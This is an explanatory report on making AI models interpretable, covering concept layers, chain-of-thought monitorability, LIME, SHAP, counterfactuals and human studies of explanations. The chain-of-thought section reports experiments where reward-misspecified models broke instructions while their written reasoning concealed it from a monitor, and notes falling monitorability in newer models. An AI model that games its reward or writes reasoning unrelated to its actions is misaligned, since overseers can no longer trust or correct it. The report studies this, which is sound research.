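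Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer hurts performance by training models with and without it. They used two kinds of language model and varied the computing power about a thousandfold. The layer made the models worse by the same small amount at every scale. Larger models also predicted the concept labels better. This is the right experiment because the models in each pair differ in little besides the concept layer.

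The company's other comparison is harder to interpret. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages of similarly sized models that other developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But those models also differ in their training text, design and later fine-tuning. The gap could come from the concept layer, the smaller amount of computing power, or something else. The concept layer may even lower scores by more than the gap, if unusually good training text made up some of the difference.

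Labelling the text also takes computation, though probably not much. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes about two operations per weight per token and training one takes about six. The labelling model has 0.6 billion weights, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 3% as much computation as training Steerling-8B.

A small, fixed penalty for making models readable would be a very good result. It would also be good for Guide Labs' business, so it would be very valuable for researchers with no stake in the answer to repeat the paired experiment, especially with models much larger than 8 billion weights.

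### Sparse features at every layer

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) makes more of the network readable than Guide Labs does, but gives up more to do so. In every layer, just before the small neural network, the model has to rewrite its list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Only those features reach the neural network, so it has to use them, whereas methods that look for features in a finished model leave doubt about whether the model really uses them.

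Earlier attempts at this were slow because the chip had to keep fetching the dictionary from memory. Mack and colleagues avoid storing the dictionary by giving each feature a number, from which the chip works out the feature's pattern of pluses and minuses when it needs it. Each position in the pattern has a fixed rule that picks some of the number's binary digits, and the chip counts the ones among them. An even count makes the entry a plus, and an odd count makes it a minus. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a rule that picks the first and last digits gives a count of two and a plus, while a rule that picks only the first digit gives a count of one and a minus. Whether a count is even or odd is its parity, hence the name. With well-chosen rules, different features get patterns that barely interfere with one another.

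Their larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, needed 20 billion tokens of training to predict text about as well as a dense model trained on 3 billion. They estimate that the overall training cost is 8 to 14 times that of a dense model. The larger model's features worked at least as well as features extracted from a finished dense model for detecting concepts in text, and better for steering the output. But the features have no names, so people have to work out afterwards what each one means.

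| Design | What people can see | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Every step, for a few simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, in training and in use |
| Parity bottleneck | The features entering one step of each layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost, at 1.3 billion weights |
| Concept layer | What each concept adds to the final scores | A small fixed offset, up to a thousandfold increase in training compute |

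If a dense model cost €100,000 to train, an equally capable one would cost €0.8 million to €1.4 million with parity bottlenecks and €10 million to €100 million with sparse weights. This is a much larger sacrifice than on tabular data, where a readable model often loses a few percentage points of accuracy or less. The three costs come from different teams working at different scales, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, developers who choose the concept layer because it is cheap get the least information about how the model works.

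### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without any change to the network, so this option takes far less work than the others, but it may also be the easiest to lose.

There is good reason to expect the text to be informative on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers while the model produces a token, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take one after another. To take more steps, the model has to write something down and read it back in at the bottom layer, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. Some of the working in a long enough calculation therefore has to appear in the text, usually in ordinary language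 because the model first learned from text that people wrote.

The model could solve easy problems without writing out its reasoning. It may still write some, because training has given it a tendency to, but its answer may not depend on what it writes. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety in such cases, and that some harmful actions may not need much reasoning.

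A chain of thought can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a model flags a tax declaration and writes that the expenses are all round numbers and that the postal district has a history of fraud. Twenty other things may also have influenced the flag, but the inspector has still learned that the model used the district and can object to that. However, a clear, sensible chain of thought may also have had nothing to do with the answer.

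Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that faithfulness is hard to test because comparing a model's chain of thought with its computation requires already understanding the computation. They therefore measure legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each from 0 to 4, only on hard questions that the tested model answered correctly.

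Five models from 2025 scored highly on both legibility and coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.8% of the available points for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and the lowest scorer, Qwen3 235B, got 97.3% and 95.3%. DeepSeek-R1 lost some points for occasionally switching to Chinese. These scores show that the models wrote down enough for a reader to reach the answer, but not that the models reached it the same way.

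### How training rewards can empty the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly reward reasoning for looking good. Korbak and colleagues worry that if developers also score the reasoning, such as for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning that has less to do with its answers. Scoring only the answers can still affect how the reasoning looks, because the same weights produce both.

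In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, showed that a badly chosen reward for the answers can be enough. They trained three models on three tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions:

- The instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The instructions asked for a fair comparison of two answers that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini.
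- The instructions asked for working code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

They also trained control models with rewards that matched the instructions. Another language model, the monitor, read the instructions and the chain of thought and judged whether the trained model was pursuing some other goal.

The models trained on the wrong rewards violated the instructions 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, some answers were three times the word limit, though their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. On the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped when the reasoning contained a draft of the answer, but it could not detect a preference for Gemini that the text never mentioned.

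A sensible developer wouldn't deliberately choose rewards as crude as those in this experiment, but could easily create a milder conflict by accident. Suppose a lender tells a model to consider only income and debts, but rewards it for matching past decisions that also depended on where people lived. The model could learn to use the address while mentioning only income and debts in its written reasoning. The lender would be unwise to send that reasoning to a refused applicant as the explanation that the CJEU requires.

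Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model a sample of the training run's outputs and their rewards, and asked it to work out what the reward favoured. For the word-limit task, it correctly answered that responses over the limit earned high rewards. They then trained the original model again, adding this description to the instructions for half of its attempts, so that it learned to mention the real goal in its reasoning even without the description.

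The monitor now caught 85% of the cases instead of 18%. It also raised more false alarms, so a combined score that penalises them rose by less, from 0.13 to 0.37 out of 1. Some of those alarms were reasonable. On the coding task, the monitor lost points for flagging a model that had set out to write faulty code and had failed every test, because the reward required the code to pass at least one. Others were mistakes, such as flagging properly trained models that had correctly rated two equally good answers as a tie.

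The remedy makes the reasoning more honest about a bad reward but does not change the reward. The retrained models still broke the instructions 79% of the time on average. A developer who learns from the description that the reward is wrong should fix it, and this may be the method's main use.

### What developers could disclose

Readable reasoning is becoming less dependable. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its earlier models but still found its reasoning legible. The near-perfect scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the newest models.

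In a November 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman argue that reading the chain of thought works only if five conditions hold, and they propose what developers should disclose about each.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | Access to the unedited reasoning, and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
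| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, by type of task |
| It reflects what the model computed | Results from several tests of faithfulness, before and after the final stages of training |
| A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It helps more than watching actions alone | How well monitors do with the reasoning, with the actions, and with both |

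Each condition depends on those above it, so if several measures get worse at once, the one nearest the top of the table is the best place to start looking. Details of the design matter because a model can keep writing fluent text after its calculations have stopped depending on that text. Some experimental designs pass numbers through the same layers repeatedly, which allows longer calculations without writing any text. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it.

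No single test can show whether the reasoning is faithful, so the proposal includes several. One adds a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Another alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, as it should if the model is using the text. Yan and Hewitt's results are also a good argument for the last two rows of the table, because reasoning about a word limit could get full marks for legibility even if the model then ignores the limit.

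Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 with this list. All three companies fully reported how much the reasoning helps a monitor, but only partly reported the other four items. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. That is a little generous, since four of the five were reported only in part. The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so a buyer cannot compare their scores.

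Access to the unedited reasoning will probably be the hardest to get, because competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The proposal therefore limits access to governments, accredited researchers and similar outsiders. Several developers have already shared unedited reasoning, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

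Publishing the numbers does not oblige anyone to act on them. OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra, drew criticism for it, and released the model anyway. The proposal sets no minimum scores, and it lets developers choose the tests so that better ones can replace old ones. A tax office that wants to rely on a model's reasoning would have to specify the tests and minimum scores in its contract and require the supplier to repeat the tests for every new version.

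## Explaining single decisions of an opaque model

Most methods for explaining a single decision of an opaque model rely on running the model many times. When a lender's model scores an applicant, for example, a separate program changes the applicant's data, records how the output changes, and turns the results into a short account called a post-hoc explanation. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque one around a single case, SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and counterfactual search looks for a change to the data that would have reversed the decision. These methods work with almost any model, but they often give different accounts of the same decision, and the lender usually chooses which one the applicant sees.

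### A small credit case

Suppose a lender's model considers only whether an applicant has a low income and whether they are in arrears, meaning behind on earlier payments. It gives a risk score of 0.80 to people with both problems, 0.20 to people with one, and 0 to people with neither. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.45. Of its 600 past applicants, 300 had low incomes, and 100 of those were in arrears. Nobody with a higher income was in arrears. (All these numbers are invented.)

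The lender refuses an applicant who has a low income and is in arrears. The model scores this applicant 0.80, and would give a score of 0.20 if only one of those facts were true. To see how much each fact mattered, a program can hide one fact from the model. The model cannot run with a blank, so the program fills the gap with values from past applicants and averages the resulting scores. One past applicant in six was in arrears, so hiding the arrears gives ⅙ × 0.80 + ⅚ × 0.20 = 0.30. Half had low incomes, so hiding the income gives ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.50. Hiding both gives the average score of all 600 people, which is 0.20.

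| What the model knows | Average score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.20 | Approve |
| Low income only | 0.30 | Approve |
| Arrears only | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Both facts | 0.80 | Refuse |

Hiding the arrears lowers the score by 0.50 and changes the decision, while hiding the income lowers it by 0.30 and leaves the decision the same. The two drops add up to 0.80, but the two facts together raised the score by only 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. Each fact makes the other count for more, so adding the drops counts part of the effect twice. Anyone explaining the score with a single number for each fact has to decide how to treat this overlap.

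### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by hiding some of the facts.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original case.
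4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the opaque model's outputs.

The last step chooses the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z ranges over the copies, f(z) is the opaque model's score for z, g(z) is the simple model's score, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The explanation is the set of numbers by which g multiplies the inputs.

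In the credit case, the four rows of the table can serve as the copies. With equal weights, LIME gives 0.20 to low income and 0.40 to arrears. If every hidden fact halves a copy's weight, the figures become 0.23 and 0.43, though the model and the applicant are the same. The simple model also slightly underestimates the applicant's real score of 0.80, giving 0.75 with equal weights and 0.78 with unequal ones, because a plain sum cannot represent two facts that reinforce each other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is highly nonlinear near the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing users the result.

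LIME can help developers find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed a fault that the accuracy figure did not reveal: the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

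### Dividing the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP from the economics of sharing out a joint profit, which Lloyd Shapley worked on in the 1950s. The program reveals the facts to the model one at a time and credits each fact with the change in the score. Because the order matters, it averages over every possible order:

| Order | Credit to low income | Credit to arrears |
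|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Arrears first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the rise of 0.60. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only those inputs. The factorials count how many of the possible orders reveal exactly the set S before i. With two inputs, each set gets a weight of one half.

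Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an explanation should have when it gives each input a share of the model's score. The shares should add up to the score, a missing input should get no share, and an input's share should not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. They prove that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. Computing these values directly requires considering every set of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. For models built from decision trees, however, a fast method computes the shares exactly (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

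SHAP looks more exact than it is because its shares add up neatly to the total. In the credit case, the shares imply that hiding the income would lower the score by 0.20 and hiding the arrears would lower it by 0.40. The actual drops are 0.30 and 0.50. No pair of shares could match both drops and still add up to the total of 0.60, because the drops add up to 0.80.

### What "unknown" means

The proof that Shapley values are unique takes v(S) as given, but somebody has to decide how to fill in the hidden facts. The credit case so far has filled them in with values from all past applicants, whichever of this applicant's facts were known. The program could instead use only past applicants who share the known fact. A third of the people with low incomes were in arrears, so the score with income alone becomes ⅓ × 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.20 = 0.40. Everyone in arrears had a low income, so the score with arrears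 alone becomes 0.80. Or the lender could compare the applicant only with other people on low incomes.

| Hidden facts come from | Neither | Income only | Arrears only | Both | Income's share | Arrears' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Past applicants who share the known fact | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Past applicants with low incomes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

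Income's share can therefore be 0.20, 0.10 or 0 for the same applicant, model and formula. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the method in the middle row, but their approximations often treat the inputs as independent, which gives the result in the top row. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent, and income and arrears rarely are.

Both ways of filling the gaps can mislead. Drawing values from everybody makes the model score people who may not exist, such as the higher earner in arrears. Drawing them from similar people can attribute part of a score to inputs that the model ignores, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a model used postal district but not ethnicity, this version of SHAP could still assign part of the score to ethnicity, because ethnicity helps to predict district. An auditor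 looking for proxies might welcome that, but a lender that has to state which factors it used would give a false answer if it reported ethnicity. Sarpong and Commey recommend drawing values from everybody by default for tree-based models, and discussing the alternative where inputs are closely related.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives no shares. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the example of an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. It is also the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested might be enough in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The program searches for

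the x′ closest to x for which the model's decision is different

where x is the applicant's data and x′ is an altered version. The search needs some measure of distance, and the choice of measure affects the result. If the program counts €1,000 of income as one step and one missed payment as another, it will prefer clearing two missed payments to earning €5,000 more. If it counts €10,000 as one step, it will prefer the extra income.

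In the credit case, either clearing the arrears or having a higher income would have brought the score to 0.20 and led to approval. This is consistent with the earlier finding that hiding the income makes no difference, because hiding it averages over low and higher incomes, while the counterfactual uses a higher one. The advice about income is less reliable than the advice about arrears because no past applicant had both a higher income and arrears, so the lender has no evidence that 0.20 is a sensible score for such a person.

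Wachter and colleagues argue that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than the single closest one, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change. They also stress that a counterfactual describes the model, not causes in the world. It can show that the model would have approved an applicant with a higher income, but not whether income affects repayment.

A single decision usually has many counterfactuals, meaning changes to the inputs that would have reversed it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a standard dataset of German credit applicants with 20 inputs and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.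 An applicant who spends a year following the lender's advice could therefore find that it no longer applies if the lender has replaced its model in the meantime.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often explanations conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the score, but they did not mind if the methods produced different numbers.

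The researchers then used four datasets to compare LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, meaning the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. A neural network used only seven inputs from the records of COMPAS, the reoffending score, but 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked those inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has more inputs, and worse again on news articles, where each word is an input. For the articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

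Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and the slope falls to 0.034, which is almost flat. A method that reports the slope at x = 1 makes the input look unimportant, while a method that adds up the slopes from 0 to 1 credits it with the full 0.993. Both are correct, because a small further change in x would barely alter the output, even though x accounts for the output.

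Users often do not know which of these they have been given. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, and letting developers set how much they agree. That could make explanations less confusing, but methods can agree and all be wrong, so agreement that training has rewarded is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

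### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an input's share can fail completely as a guide to what would happen if the input changed, though people often use it as one. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and a reference average, and when the model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method must treat each input separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path, both have these properties.

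Suppose a model whose only input is income gives an applicant who earns €30,000 a risk score of 0.50, and the average score is 0.30. The shares assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference, so income gets 0.20, however the score changes at nearby incomes. In one model with this score and average, earning slightly more lowers the score, while in another the score rises until €35,000 and then falls. The applicant gets the same explanation from both models and cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help.

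Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. Suppose somebody uses only the shares to decide whether raising an input would raise the score. Let the sensitivity be the rate at which they correctly recognise models where it would not, and the specificity the rate at which they correctly recognise models where it would, each measured on the model where they do worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

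A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem covers the worst case, and real models may not behave like the ones in the proof. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the model was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the test case. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

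This makes Shapley values a bad basis for advice, even though they correctly divide up the difference between a score and an average. They are also a bad basis for conclusions such as one that Bilodeau and colleagues quote from a study of cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to show that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

They propose changing the input and rerunning the model as often as necessary. In their example, someone wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot jump too sharply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Running most credit models that many times takes little compute, but the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs that change together.

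### Biased models that look innocent

LIME and SHAP depend partly on how a model scores artificial cases. In the credit case, no applicant has both a higher income and arrears. If the developer changed the model's score for that combination from 0.20 to 0.80, every past applicant would still get the same result, but the Shapley shares would change from 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.05 and 0.55.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the way explanation programs test a model on artificial cases. They built models that judged real cases purely by race or sex but used harmless inputs to judge the artificial ones. They tested these models on three datasets: COMPAS records, crime data from American communities, and German credit data. When the models used one harmless input as a decoy, LIME ranked it as the most important input in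 100%, 100% and 91% of test cases, respectively. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. One decoy removed race or sex from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases, but two decoys did so in only about 70% of cases on the first two datasets.

The models built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the original biased model for only 75% to 91% of real people, depending on the dataset. Models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so using both methods would have exposed some of them. An auditor with real records could also have found this bias immediately, without the explanations, by comparing refusal rates by race.

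One kind of repair keeps the artificial cases realistic, so that the model cannot treat them differently from real ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires a second model to generate the cases, and someone then has to check that model too. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the attack. Developers are likely to keep finding new ways to disguise their models as long as auditors rely on explanations that the model's owner can anticipate.

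### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan applicant who may want to sue. In an adversarial setting, the lender has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest. It may not need outright fraud to get them, because it can choose the explanation method, the settings, the data for comparison, and the model itself. In one of Bordt and colleagues' examples, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each.

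Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model's single decisions cannot settle a dispute, because no fact about a complicated model makes one explanation the correct one. An examiner can check whether a lender's explanation is consistent with its model, but only with permission to run the model. They argue that an examiner who has that permission should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly for discrimination or other faults.

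This is convincing for regulators and expert witnesses, and less convincing for the applicant, who usually cannot run the model but may still spot wrong data in an explanation. Some explanations are also better than others, even though there is no single correct one, because an authority can at least rerun the model to check whether a counterfactual is true.

A regulator could narrow the lender's choice by fixing the explanation method, settings and comparison data in advance. American lenders may currently choose between comparison groups when they pick their principal reasons. Even with fixed settings, a lender could still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations. Bordt and colleagues expected models that people can read to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

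### Looking inside large networks

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search only change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers can also search a trained network for internal features, patterns of activity that respond to a particular concept. One technique trains a second network to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of such patterns. People read the texts that activate an entry, guess what it represents, and then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the output changes as expected. This could reveal that a language model infers an applicant's ethnicity from the wording of a letter, even though no input states it.

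Inspecting a model's internals is better at producing leads than complete explanations, since the model may not use the features that people find in it. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability"*, a review of machine learning in physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) observe that inspections of image networks often yield only visual impressions that are hard to connect to anything physically meaningful. They also note that users of the common proprietary language models have no access to the internals. A lender that rents such a model must rely on the supplier to inspect it, or study its decisions by changing the inputs.

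### Checking an explanation against the model

Before a lender sends an explanation, it can test whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. The simplest test is to hide or change the facts the explanation cites. If the decision stays the same, the explanation has probably missed something, such as another fact that was enough on its own. The opposite test is to keep only the cited facts and see whether the model still reaches the same decision. In the credit case, an explanation that cites arrears passes both tests, while one that cites low income fails both.

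The replacement values should be realistic, since a score can fall just because the altered case is unlike anything in the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues deal with this by removing the cited inputs from the training data and retraining the model. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. It also measures how well a new model can do without those inputs, which is not quite the same as how the old model used them.

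A lender can test an explanation method on a model with a known fault. It trains a copy of its model to rely on a planted signal, confirms that the copy does so, and checks whether the method ranks that signal near the top. The lender can also scramble the model's weights or train it on random outcomes. The explanations should then change a great deal, and if they stay the same, the method cannot be describing what the model learned. Some popular methods for highlighting parts of images failed this test. Passing one test is not enough, because a method that ranks first on one measure of faithfulness often ranks last on another.

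The lender should next repeat the explanation, because LIME draws its copies at random and two runs can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The lender should also vary the weights, the number of copies and the comparison group, and note which conclusions hold across the runs.

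Then it can compare methods. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both methods explain the same output, use the same inputs, and fill in hidden facts in the same way, and that each has used enough samples. Only if the results still differ do the methods really disagree. For the refused applicant, the comparison looks like this:

| Check | Low income | Arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the fact, filling in from all past applicants | Score 0.50, still refused | Score 0.30, approved |
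| Change the fact | Score 0.20, approved, but no past applicant was like this | Score 0.20, approved |
| LIME, two sets of weights | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| SHAP, three meanings of "unknown" | 0 to 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

The lender can safely write that arrears were the main reason and that the model would have approved the application without them. It should also mention that the model used income, but it has no good basis for saying that income accounted for a third of the decision. The regulator's file should contain the whole table, the settings and the model version. If the methods had ranked the two facts differently, the lender should have said so in the letter or had a loan officer decide the case again and give their own reasons.

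## Testing whether explanations help people decide

A loan officer can have an explanation that matches the model exactly and still make a bad decision. The officer may misread it, skip it, or find it so convincing that they stop checking the case. Faithfulness tests cannot detect this, because they only compare the explanation with the model. Researchers who test explanations on people have mostly found that explanations make people agree with a model more often, including when the model is wrong.

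### What to measure

| What the explanation might help people do | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Predict the model | Distance between the model's output and a person's guess at it |
| Catch its errors | Share of wrong outputs that the person replaces with the right answer |
| Decide well | Accuracy of final decisions, compared with people who see the same outputs without explanations |
| Contest a decision | Share of wrong decisions that the affected person gets reversed |

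People's own ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. The participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

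### Clear models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw only the apartment's details and the model's prediction. Others also saw the model's arithmetic, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some versions of the model used two inputs and others eight, but their predictions were almost always the same, so differences in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

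In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the arithmetic corrected this error less than the others did.

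A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before seeing the model, and the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting errors. The researchers suspected that the arithmetic had overloaded people and they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they told some people that the apartment was unusual, and those people corrected the clear and opaque models about equally.

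One linear model of apartment prices is a narrow basis for general conclusions about readable models, but a lender still should not assume that its officers will catch a readable model's mistakes during ordinary work. Caruana's colleagues noticed the dangerous asthma rule while examining a model, not while deciding whether to admit a patient.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%.

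They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted scored 88%.

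Explaining only the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, these explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided, which may have taught them to be sceptical.

Experiments with language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to choose drugs for 15 patients each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The overall gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

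The students lost 6.6 points from explanations of wrong advice when the AI also showed probabilities, compared with 3.1 when it simply recommended one drug. The more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, whom a hospital would most want checking the AI, lost the most, at 12.4 points.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict strangers' incomes or students' exam results. GPT-4o's explanations ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. None measurably changed people's accuracy, but explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

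*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened new ideas. Those with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection, and more persuasive explanations contributed to this. A lender would find the same tendency hard to notice, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

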